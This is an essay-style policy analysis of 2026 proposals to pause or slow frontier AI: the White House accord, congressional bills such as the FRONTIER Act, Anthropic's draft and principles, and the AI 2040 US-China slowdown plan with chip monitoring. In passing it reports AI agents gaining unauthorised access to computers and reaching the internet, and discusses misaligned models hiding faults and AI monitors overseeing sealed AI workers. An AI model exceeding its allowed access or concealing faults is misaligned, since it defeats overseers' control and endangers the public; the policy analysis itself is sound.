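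Someone who agrees with him that the future can be valuable even if humans don't survive will see less to gain from a pause. Most people will disagree, and the comparison can also be used against him. The hunter-gatherers who lost their land and their lives had good reason to want the farmers to come more slowly, whatever the farmers' descendants later did with the world. People alive now are in the hunter-gatherers' position, except that they still have some say over how fast AI develops.

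## The White House accord and the bills in Congress

In February, Anthropic was able to drop its promise to pause because nobody outside the company had to agree. A law is harder to drop, and because it also binds a company's rivals, the company has much less reason to break it. American politicians had an unusually good chance to write one in the fall of 2026, because several leading developers were asking for rules and their models had repeatedly gained access over the summer to computers they were not supposed to reach. By early December, President Trump had obtained a voluntary accord from six companies, but Congress had passed none of the bills before it.

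### The accord of September 29

Parekh recalls that Washington first dismissed the September appeal for a slowdown as a hoax. Seventeen days after the appeal, Trump hosted Amodei, Zuckerberg, Huang and other technology executives for lunch at the White House, but he still did not favor regulation. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump vowed that morning not to "stifle" a technology he expects to surpass the Industrial Revolution.

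By evening he and six companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its name comes from the term that Trump ordered federal agencies that day to use in place of "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Huang of Nvidia. They agreed that companies training frontier models should have four layers of control:

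1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

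The accord has no penalties and no one to enforce it, and it never requires a company to pause. Trump called it "morally binding". When reporters asked why anyone should trust the companies to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people" (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026).

When Brockman signed, OpenAI had already halted its frontier training because an agent had reached the internet nine days earlier. None of the four layers would have required that halt. If an outside auditor finds that a company's controls have failed, the board committee should make sure they are fixed, but the company can keep training in the meantime.

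Two of the layers already looked weak. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team is of little use if executives dismiss its warnings. Outside checks are also limited if a company chooses its evaluators, because it can decide not to use one of them. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Anthropic had recently decided not to submit its model Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing.

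The accord still has some value. Zuckerberg and Huang, who had both opposed a collective slowdown, endorsed outside audits, and it will be awkward for Meta to refuse them now. The text also says that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks, who had dared the companies to slow down on their own, said that they were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

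### The bill that one senator stopped

The same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, tried to pass a bill for mandatory safety reviews. It would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have had to give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have had to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

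Warner asked for unanimous consent, which passes a bill without a vote unless a senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. He thought the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the growing patchwork of state laws, and described AI as an economic and ideological race with China. Warner had argued two weeks earlier that the United States could have stronger safety rules without losing that race (PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026)).

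Since one objection is enough, we can't tell from the episode how the Senate would have voted. Warner claimed that no member of either party he had spoken to thought Congress should do nothing. But such a bill would normally start in Cruz's committee, and Cruz had a competing bill.

Cruz had been negotiating the bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. According to Reuters reporting summarized by Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, developers would have a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes, and the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would hold or who would run the safety tests. Earlier in September, Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, had considered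 the bill the most likely route to a law in 2026. By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz said he was frustrated that any committee action would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Some Republicans wanted to go faster. Josh Hawley, who had refused to consider an antitrust waiver for AI companies, called for compulsory testing before models are deployed. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had already pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill. Brian Schatz, a Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, doubted that "companies that are rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would put safety before their share price. Although Schatz supported urgent action, he thought the Senate should take up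 the issue after the election, and return to Washington sooner only if AI caused a catastrophe.

### Who could stop what, and on what evidence

The leading bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is in the U.S. House of Representatives. The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Anthropic's two proposals are a draft bill that Politico published in October and the principles in Amodei's November essay. The table compares the House bill and both proposals with the Senate negotiators' plan.

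| Proposal | Who could order a stop | What they could stop | Evidence they would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July) | The secretary of commerce | Development, deployment or internal use | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Senate negotiators' plan (September) | The government, though the company could challenge it in court | Release of certain advanced models | A judgment that the model is unsafe |
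| Anthropic's draft (October) | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | Release or use | A foreseeable and imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage |
| Amodei's principles (November) | The government or licensed testers | Release or internal training | Failed tests, or abilities that have outrun safety and security |

Pausing AI at human level would require authority over training and internal use, because a human-level model could speed up its developer's research long before it is released. The Senate plan covers only releases, but the FRONTIER Act goes further. According to the policy newsletter Policy Gradients, the act includes an emergency authority to suspend a model's development as well as its deployment. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on LessWrong, adds that the orders could cover models a company uses only internally.

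The evidence required is a bigger difficulty. The FRONTIER Act defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as a present or impending danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The danger has to come from a model helping with a weapon, committing cyberattacks or other crimes unsupervised, or evading control. This definition would suit an emergency like the one OpenAI had in July. But an order based on an emergency is easiest to defend for days or weeks, while a late pause would have to last for months and might have to begin before any emergency. A secretary could argue that a human-level system nobody understands is itself an impending danger, but the company's lawyers would reply that no particular incident was in sight.

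A power to halt training has little effect if the official who holds it is unwilling to use it. The secretary of commerce works for the president, and Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The FRONTIER Act offers one way around this by letting state attorneys general who choose to receive companies' reports sue developers for breaking its disclosure rules. But they could not issue emergency orders, and a suit by the US attorney general over the same violations would put their suits on hold.

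### What the FRONTIER Act would do with a promise to pause

The act would require a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. If Anthropic's 2023 safety policy had been such a framework, the company's promise to stop training would have been binding under federal law, and the attorney general could have asked a court to enforce it.

The maximum fine for a violation is $1 million a day, which is about half a percent of the roughly $184 million a day that Anthropic took in during the third quarter of 2026. In the earlier example, a developer about the size of Anthropic lost $30 billion in revenue over three years by stopping alone for six weeks, or roughly $700 million for each day of the delay. The fine would not persuade that developer to stop, but a court order might, because executives who defy one can go to jail.

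However, the act would hold a developer only to its current framework, which the developer could rewrite as long as it published a justification within 30 days of any significant change. Anthropic published its reasons when it dropped the pause in February 2026, so the act would probably have allowed that change. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for every framework and could in principle include a pause clause, but the bill does not require it to.

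As a second check, each of the biggest companies would have to hire a government-licensed outside evaluator. The evaluator would report to the company and the Commerce Department at least every six months on whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. These reviews would cover the company's internal use of its models, and evaluators could lose their licenses if models they had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. These rules would address part of Karpf's complaint about evaluators who depend on the companies they inspect.

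But the act treats a model's catastrophic risk as acceptable if the model's benefits outweigh it. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, a model expected to bring $100 billion in benefits passes when the chance of catastrophe is below 1 percent. A human-level model expected to bring $2 trillion passes when the chance is below 20 percent. An evaluator might assume that a more capable model could do more damage, and nobody can estimate these numbers precisely. Still, the standard becomes looser as AI becomes more valuable, which is when advocates of a late pause need it to be strict. Dickens worries that profit will bias the people deciding whether to stop, and the act would make the value of continuing part of the legal test.

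The definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out lawful activity by the federal government. If the Pentagon used a human-level model in a lawful operation that went badly wrong, the danger would not count as a reason to stop the model. Such an exemption would be some evidence for Dickens's view of how governments behave once AI becomes militarily important.

The timetable may be the most serious weakness. If the act became law on January 1, 2027, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing evaluators. If the department took all 180 days and then licensed the first evaluator immediately, the largest companies would have until the middle of 2028 to hire one. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks that full recursive self-improvement might arrive in 2027, according to Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026).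 If he is right, the evaluators would start work after the point at which advocates of a late pause would want development to stop.

### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's principles

Anthropic's draft would have made a stop harder to obtain than the FRONTIER Act would. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and prove its case there, and that no other agency could suspend a model. Hashim notes that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", objected that it did not require the court to consider the harm of not issuing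 one.

That omission could decide a case. Suppose blocking a model would cost $30 billion, and the model has a 1 percent chance of doing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, so blocking is worthwhile. A sensible judge would consider the expected damage anyway, but the developer's lawyers could point out that the list includes the cost of blocking and not the damage it would prevent.

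After its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic has good reason to fear a secretary who can halt its research by signing an order, and so to want a court involved. Cruz, who has no particular reason to protect Anthropic, also wanted judges involved.

The dispute is over whether the company or the government should have to wait while a court decides. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could stop a model first, and the company would presumably sue to restart it. Under Anthropic's draft, the company could continue until the government won in court. Judge Lin took 27 days to suspend the sanctions against Anthropic. If a court took that long over a model that was improving its successor, the developer could gain most of a month of progress before it was ordered to stop. A law could let officials impose a short stop immediately but require them to persuade a judge to extend it, which would protect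 the company without leaving the model running.

The draft's evaluators were also weaker, since they could certify themselves and developers could pay them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected auditors to compete by offering the cheapest, least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department could never set standards for them or decide what makes a model safe, so only a new act of Congress could have tightened the rules. Hashim did like parts of the draft, including its provisions on company security, escaped models and the automation of AI research, and he acknowledged that the FRONTIER Act lacks some of them.

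Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft translated older proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices. It left out Amodei's ideas about pacing because Anthropic was still working out whether they could become law. Cimino also promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws, which he admitted was "not precise enough". The reply did not satisfy Mowshowitz, who argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that a bill a company circulates shows what it is willing to settle for, and that this one was unacceptable even as a compromise.

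Six weeks after the leak, Amodei proposed something much stricter. Under his five principles, which Parekh summarizes, companies at or near the frontier would:

- assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents;
- submit to tests by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block both releases and internal training;
- admit embedded evaluators;
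- wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one;
- stop training or deploying models whose capabilities pass a threshold without matching gains in safety and security.

The last principle is close to the conditional commitment that Anthropic abandoned in February, except that the law would also impose it on the company's American rivals. Amodei now wants such a law. This is consistent with Anthropic's reasons for abandoning the commitment, since he says the company could not safely make it alone.

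The legal wait of 60 to 90 days would be four to six times as long as Anthropic's voluntary one. If a new model doubled the speed of research, the wait would delay progress by 30 to 45 days. The effect would be larger if AI did all the research. If each model could build its successor in a month, there would be twelve generations in a year without a wait, but only about three with a 90-day wait before each new model could start work. A 90-day wait would also nearly match the 3.6-month pause that Bostrom recommends in his scenario when the starting risk is 20 percent, though it would be far shorter than the 1.3 years he recommends at 50 percent.

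This wait has a practical advantage over an emergency order because it would begin automatically, without an official having to accuse a company of endangering the public or the company having to admit it. People would still argue over what counts as "significantly more capable", and a developer might release many small improvements to stay below that threshold. Amodei has written an outline rather than a bill, and most of the trouble over Anthropic's previous bill came from a few paragraphs of its text.

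### The laws already in force

California's SB 53 cannot be used to halt a training run. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, but it doesn't require those frameworks to include a pause. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also regulate frontier AI, but the state laws that the federal bills would displace mostly concern disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The federal government does even less. Days before Obernolte and Trahan published an early draft of their bill in June, Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, ArcaMax reports.

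Someone who wanted to stop a dangerous model today would probably have to sue. Calvin thinks Anthropic's draft would make it harder to get a court order restricting a frontier model's development, which implies that a court might grant one under existing law. But a lawsuit over a model that has not yet hurt anyone would be hard to win, and developers cannot plan for one.

Preemption, the power of federal law to override state law, has caused so much argument because the states could pass stronger laws. According to BillTrack50, the FRONTIER Act would block new state duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for frontier AI, but leave consumer protection and the protection of minors to the states. Anthropic's draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. But Amodei has since argued, in passages that Mowshowitz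 quotes, that federal law should mainly set minimum standards that states can build on, and that companies should remain liable for harm even if they have obeyed every rule.

### Could voters outweigh the money?

Dickens's strongest objection to his own argument is that people who lose their jobs to AI might demand a stop strongly enough to outweigh the profits. The events of 2026 are an early and rather discouraging test of how easily public alarm becomes law. Roll Call reported in September that the public was growing more skeptical of AI as incidents of models hacking into government databases became more common. Hashim thought the subject had become far more important to politicians since July. Members of both parties had written bills, and an election was five weeks away, but Congress went home without acting. House Speaker Mike Johnson promised to keep "steady hands at the wheel".

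But the alarm was mostly about safety, not work. Warner told the Senate that if it failed on safety, it might never get to workforce problems. Mass unemployment could produce a much larger and angrier movement, since it would personally hurt far more people, but the bills of 2026 would help that movement very little. Under the FRONTIER Act's definition, an AI system that put ten million people out of work would not be a catastrophic risk, because it would not have killed or injured them or damaged their property. Voters who wanted to stop AI to save jobs would need a different law, and Congress has struggled to pass even the narrower safety bills.

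The elections in November brought what Parekh calls a "blue wave". This should help Warner and Schatz, and it may explain why Amodei's position on state laws changed so much in six weeks. But people vote for Democrats for many reasons, so the result doesn't show that voters want to slow AI. Trump also keeps his veto until January 2029, and overriding it would take two-thirds of both chambers, including many Republicans.

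Economic motives were visible throughout. Trump treats American leadership in AI as part of his legacy, and Cruz cited competition with China among his reasons for caution about Warner's bill. Neither position required denying the danger, and Cruz said he shared the concern. For now, the promise of growth and the fear of China have been enough to delay a law that most of its opponents say they want in some form. Public hostility has done more to push the companies into voluntary steps, which they can take or reverse in weeks.

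### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics like Sacks suspect that the companies asking for rules want to keep out competitors. Expensive audits and licensing are a small burden for a company with revenue of $17 billion a quarter, but might ruin a startup. Amodei acknowledged the accusation in September and replied that Anthropic had called for regulation for years in spite of it. But a company could also lobby persistently for rules that suit it.

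The rules proposed in the bills would cost the leading developers more than anyone else, which makes them a poor way to protect those companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, only a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed evaluator. A company with less than $1 billion in AI spending would not need a framework, though it would have to publish a report on each frontier model and disclose serious incidents. Amodei's principles likewise apply only at or near the frontier.

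The October draft supports a different charge, that Anthropic wanted weak federal rules to escape strong state ones. Hashim thought the company's business interests had won out over its concern for safety. This charge is more plausible than the first, because the draft combined lenient audits with a ban on stricter state action, and Anthropic changed its position only after the public had seen the text. The November principles would burden Anthropic much more. They will be easier to judge once Anthropic turns them into a bill and its lobbyists have to decide which parts to give up.

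Exempting small companies also leaves a gap that matters for a long pause. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and the Commerce Department could raise that figure but not lower it. If a dangerous model needs ten times that amount today, and better algorithms cut the requirement by two-thirds each year, a developer could train the same model without being covered by the act in a little over two years.

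## AI 2040: a plan for a US-China agreement to slow down

None of the bills before Congress would bind a Chinese developer. *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is the most detailed attempt to deal with that problem. It proposes an agreement, called Plan A, under which the United States and China slow AI development together and delay superintelligence until 2040. In the paper's scenario, superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030.

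Plan A is a recommendation, not a forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, and five co-authors wrote it as a year-by-year story because they think many policies turn out not to work once somebody goes through the details. In the story, the American government makes only good choices, while China acts as the authors expect it really would. The story can therefore show what a late slowdown would require, but not that one will happen.

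### From an election to an agreement

| Date in the scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2027 | Congress passes a modest transparency law, and the race continues |
| 2028 | AI dominates the presidential election |
| 2029 | The two countries reach a first deal and stop large-scale AI research for about six months |
| Early 2030s | Training resumes in monitored data centers, under a shared limit on capabilities |
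| Mid-2030s | Both countries pause at the level of the best human experts |
| 2040 | Developers build superintelligence |

By the time of the deal, AI can do some people's jobs and is about a year from superintelligence. Advocates of a late pause would stop development at around this point.

The political will comes from a series of alarming advances and from anxiety about jobs. AI companies have also become enormous, and Kokotajlo told Lawfare that by 2028 they might be spending more on data centers than the United States spends on its armed forces. The presidential candidates choose among five plans: race ahead, use up the American lead on a short slowdown, sabotage China's projects to gain more time, or make a deal with China either for a controlled slowdown or to shut everything down. The winner chooses the controlled slowdown.

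The first deal is crude because the two governments negotiate it in a hurry. They declare where their computing power is and halt the training of new models, but not the use of existing ones, while they work out a more lasting deal.

Under the plan, the United States gives up most of its lead, and its companies give up their technical secrets. China has to open its AI research to foreign inspectors. In return, each government can see that the other is not racing in secret, and China gets out of a race it is losing. *AI 2040* predicts strong opposition from the leading AI companies, according to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, an unofficial digest of the plan.

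### Keeping track of the chips

The plan depends on knowing where the AI chips are. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped to write parts of the plan, explains the method in *Introducing Plan A*. New chips are easier to track, since only a few companies can design them and few factories can make them. The UN's *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) says that a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips. Inspectors at the factories would make sure that every new chip went to a licensed data center.

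Most existing chips sit in data centers too large to hide, and sales records would lead inspectors to many of the others. AI 2040 estimates that inspectors would account for 98.5 percent of all existing chips this way.

The agreement then separates two kinds of data center. Those that serve customers stay as private as they are today, but engineers limit the speed of the connections between their chips, which makes training a new model there extremely inefficient. In research data centers, companies have to publish how they train each model, including the algorithms. AI 2040 calls this "total research transparency". Outside scientists could then look for dangerous methods, and rivals could catch up. Companies would still keep their models' weights secret, partly because a hidden project could use published weights to start its own rapid improvement.

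Each government, rather than a world regulator, would regulate its own companies, and the others could check the results. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, puts the cost of the first round of monitoring equipment at less than $10 billion. After that, monitoring would add between 0.1 and 1 percent to the cost of each new data center, which is tiny compared with the revenue at stake in a pause.

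### Holding AI at the level of human experts

After the first halt, both governments raise the limit on capabilities together, as fast as they think safe. They prefer to improve models with more computing power rather than new algorithms, because algorithms spread more easily than data centers. By about 2035 the best models match top professionals in nearly every field, and the two countries stop there.

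During this second pause, a vast number of AI workers look for ways to make a superintelligence safe. Nobody has to trust them completely, because they run in sealed data centers with connections so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries also watch them and report anything suspicious to people. If the safety problem remains unsolved in 2040, the pause can continue.

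The scenario's pause at expert level lasts about five years, longer than the pause in Bostrom's example even at a starting risk of 95 percent. Kokotajlo thinks a few months would be far too short. A misaligned model may hide its faults until it is too late to correct them, and researchers may have to abandon a design and start again several times.

AI 2040 argues that the slowdown should have an end date because any treaty is likely to fail eventually. Alexander's example is the American-Russian nuclear arms treaties, which lapsed after a few decades. A hidden project could also catch up over time, and better chips and algorithms would eventually let people train dangerous models on equipment too small to monitor.

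By the time of the second pause, inspectors have been working for years and nobody can keep a new discovery to themselves. A developer that broke the limit would gain less than it would today, and others would be more likely to notice. The plan therefore moves the hardest decision to 2029, when AI is already very valuable but has not yet reached its full value.

### Growth during the slowdown

Under Plan A, the economy keeps adding AI workers and robots while their abilities stay fixed, so output still grows faster than any country's ever has, reaching about 85 percent a year by 2032 or 2033. AI 2040 offers this growth as an answer to the commercial objection, Barnett's argument that stopping AI would come to mean stopping economic growth. The governments eventually limit growth to one doubling a year, partly because a difference in growth rates would upset the balance of power. Alexander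 calculates that if America grew by 150 percent a year and China by 100 percent, the American economy would grow ninefold relative to China's in ten years.

"We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. In AI 2040, only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs by 2036 or 2037. An annual payment to every citizen replaces lost wages. It starts at $25,000 in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million two years later, adjusted for falling prices.

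These figures are the least convincing part of the plan. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, doubts that growth will reach even 50 percent in 2032. He thinks the authors move far too quickly from AI that can perform a task to robots that are reliable, legal and useful in real workplaces. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz also finds the projections too optimistic but thinks the plan would still make sense if growth were much slower. That seems right, because if AI spreads slowly through the economy, the next model is worth less and stopping means giving up less.

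Growth also answers the objection only for the country as a whole, not for AI companies. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* accepts that publishing the algorithms would make these companies' profits far lower than in a race. A company would share in a booming economy but lose the chance to dominate it. The plan relies on a government strong enough to overrule the companies, which no American government has yet tried to do.

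### The authors' own odds

The authors do not expect governments to follow their advice. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that they individually give Plan A a 3 to 15 percent chance. The range in the 80,000 Hours interview is 5 to 20 percent for Plan A "or something like it". By early August, after the attack on Hugging Face, Kokotajlo had raised his estimate for Plan A from 15 to 18 percent and lowered his estimate for an unrestrained race from 30 to 20 percent. He was also encouraged that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed their employees' statement on pacing.

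Friedman reports that the project also estimates a 48 percent chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. Combined with Kokotajlo's 18 percent chance of such a deal, this leaves about a 9 percent chance that the two countries make one and it holds for a decade.

Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even under Plan A. A co-author is more hopeful in *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, estimating a 95 percent chance of a great future if governments carry out the plan well for ten years. That estimate drops to 50 percent for a crude slowdown enforced by limits on computing power, and to 20 percent for no slowdown. The 45-point difference between the plan and the crude slowdown suggests that preparation could matter more than the decision to slow down.

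### Research that needs little computing power

One critic thinks the plan monitors the wrong thing, because researchers who can still exchange ideas freely will probably discover how to train a superhuman AI on modest equipment. Plan A would require them to publish the method, and anyone with a few hidden computers could then use it.

A defender of the plan replied that about 90 percent of progress in algorithms helps only those with a great deal of computing power, and that companies would spend less on finding new methods if they could not keep them to themselves. The critic was not persuaded, because researchers developed and published many of the field's biggest advances, including the design behind today's language models, with no prospect of keeping them secret.

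Neither side can show how likely such a discovery is. An early one could make any pause unenforceable, as Bostrom also warns, and publishing it would make the method spread faster than if one laboratory kept it secret. AI 2040 accepts that risk because, in its view, openness does more than secrecy to expose unsafe research and to stop a single company from gaining too much power.

### Would a government simply take over the companies?

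One reader of the AI 2040 announcement thought the plan left out the most likely political outcome, a government takeover of the AI companies. The reader argued that a president who believed superintelligence was near would be unlikely to leave it in private hands, and that the Defense Production Act might provide the legal power to take it. In an election fought over AI, the reader added, a promise to seize the companies would be simpler and more popular than a treaty. The reader also doubted that a deal with China was compatible with private ownership.

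Krier makes a similar charge. The authors reply that they do not propose nationalization, and that a president can already use that act to take control of an AI company. They want to spread advanced AI across several countries because, in Kokotajlo's view, a group of companies in one country is "a monopoly waiting to happen".

The reader's prediction is plausible, given that Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the same act in February. A joint slowdown could still happen after nationalization, since inspectors can monitor a government's data center as well as a company's. But a state project would probably have closer ties to the armed forces, which would be much less willing to let Chinese inspectors in.

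### What happens if the deal fails

Tom Davidson supports the basic idea of Plan A but thinks it could make a later race far more dangerous. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Davidson compares the plan to stopping a fire at the gates of a city while filling the city with dry wood. Computing power keeps growing during the slowdown, by a factor of about 100 by 2033 and a further factor of 100 by 2040. If the deal then collapsed, AI could use all that computing power to improve itself.

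The table shows how long self-improvement that would have taken a year in 2030 might take in later years. Davidson uses the project's estimate that ten times the computing power makes self-improvement five times as fast. In the Lawfare interview, Kokotajlo gave a rougher figure of three times as fast.

| Deal collapses in | Growth in computing power | At five times as fast | At three times as fast |
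|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100-fold | About two weeks | About six weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000-fold | Less than a day | Four or five days |

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Davidson's essay objected that a week-long experiment still takes a week, however many computers are available. The shortest estimates are therefore probably too short. Even six weeks would leave governments very little time to react.

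AI 2040 proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". China would build its new data centers in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, so each could easily seize the other's. Each side would also hold switches that could disable the other's new chips. If the deal broke down, both would lose what they had built since signing it, without either needing to start a war.

Davidson doubts that either government would destroy the other's data centers to punish cheating. Nuclear deterrence works because neither side wants to strike first and suffer retaliation. Here the same fear would discourage a government from punishing a cheat, because if it destroyed its rival's data centers, it would lose its own. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia has already persuaded Washington to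 lift export controls on its chips, and expects far stronger lobbying against destroying them.

Dickens's objection to starting a pause also applies to enforcing one. As AI becomes more valuable, the punishment the agreement depends on becomes harder to carry out. Davidson suggests that reliable AI systems could eventually destroy the data centers automatically, but that would leave nobody to stop them from acting on a false alarm.

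His other, more practical proposal is for governments to freeze chip production and let algorithms improve slowly. If that went badly, they could build more data centers later, whereas they would struggle to get rid of existing ones. The drawbacks are that algorithms leak to hidden projects more easily than chips do, and that smaller models with cleverer designs may reason in ways people can't read. Davidson is unsure which approach is safer, but being able to change course is a good reason to start with fewer chips. Kokotajlo says Plan A could go ahead without the destruction mechanism, at greater risk.

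### Would Washington and Beijing agree?

Friedman thinks AI 2040 treats a shared danger as if it amounted to an agreement. Both governments may fear losing control of AI and still disagree about who should be ahead. Plan A attracts China by giving it American algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. But a deal that preserved the American lead would look like containment to Beijing.

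AI 2040 has the United States concede much of its lead in computing power. At the start of the deal, the United States has 80 percent of the world's computing power and China has 8 percent. By 2040, their active shares are 35 and 20 percent. Davidson worries that if the agreement then collapsed, this concession might let China win the race.

Beijing may also want something other than what *AI 2040* assumes. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy and are not aiming for AGI. For the same reason, experts at a meeting described in FAS's *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026) warned against calling the competition a simple race. A government with those aims might welcome a slowdown at the frontier but see little reason to admit foreign inspectors in exchange. Friedman adds that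 China officially supports international AI safety but insists strongly on sovereignty and self-reliance.

Mowshowitz replies that many agreements looked impossible until somebody signed them. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo points to the Second World War, when the United States and the Soviet Union planned campaigns together even while the Soviets spied on the Manhattan Project. But those two countries had a common enemy that was already attacking. For the United States and China to cooperate similarly, the danger from AI would have to become about as obvious, and that might happen only when it was too late for a safe agreement.

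Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about the order. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to adopt matching rules, because a working American system would make the offer more credible.

### What a lead of six months allows

Amodei treats the American lead over China as the limit on how far democracies can slow down. Kokotajlo puts that lead at "something like six months". Anthropic has argued that the United States could extend it to between 12 and 24 months by enforcing its chip controls and stopping Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models.

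Suppose American companies are six months ahead of China and want to stop for 18 months to work on safety. The table shows how far ahead they would be afterward in three situations. In the last one, China hides 1.5 percent of its chips, the share that AI 2040 estimates inspectors might miss. Kokotajlo's rough figure implies that research with a tenth of the computing power would go at a third of the speed. By the same figure, the hidden project would advance at about a seventh of the speed of China's full program.

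| Time since the stop | America stops alone | Both stop | Both stop, but China cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 months ahead | 6 months ahead | 6 months ahead |
| 6 months | Level | 6 months ahead | 5.2 months ahead |
| 12 months | 6 months behind | 6 months ahead | 4.4 months ahead |
| 18 months | 12 months behind | 6 months ahead | 3.6 months ahead |

Amodei's limit applies fully in the first situation and hardly at all in the others. Once both countries have stopped, the length of the pause depends on how well they can check each other. The hidden project would need more than three and a half years to catch up. If a project working at full speed would then need another year to reach superintelligence, the hidden project would need about 11 years in total, which is consistent with AI 2040's estimate of more than a decade. The hidden project could move faster if it used research that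 others had to publish.

Even a unilateral pause might last longer than the table suggests. Kokotajlo believes much of China's progress depends on copying American progress, so slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones. If Chinese developers fell to half speed when American ones stopped, a six-month lead would last a year. Richard Ngo, who helped critique drafts of the plan, objects more fundamentally to talk of a race, because a country that loses control of its AI wins nothing by finishing first.

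### The time that is left

Some of the equipment for checking an agreement already exists as prototypes. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the engineering firm Amodo describes its pilot system, which records the traffic between chips on a rack of Nvidia hardware so that inspectors can repeat some of the work and compare the results. Another company, Lucid Computing, lets a government-funded team try to defeat such devices. Alexander thinks the full set of equipment could be ready in one to two years. But Friedman reports that, by the project's own assessment, essential work on inspections and large-scale monitoring had not begun or was behind schedule.

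Friedman would start with smaller steps, such as crisis hotlines, advance notice of large projects, and joint tests for a few catastrophic abilities. The two governments agreed at a state visit on a hotline for AI incidents. It could keep either side from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack, but neither could use it to confirm that the other had stopped training.

AI 2040's authors are also working on smaller steps. They have proposed limits on how companies divide their computing power, for example 80 percent for serving customers and 20 percent for research. Under such a rule, a company could keep its income while developing its next model more slowly, and inspectors would get practice measuring what data centers do.

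Plan A gives governments until 2029 to prepare. On November 10, 2026, the AI Futures Project announced that it now expects AI to rapidly improve itself in 2027. If that is right, President Trump, who has rejected slowing down, will be the one to decide whether to do it, probably before the monitoring equipment is ready.
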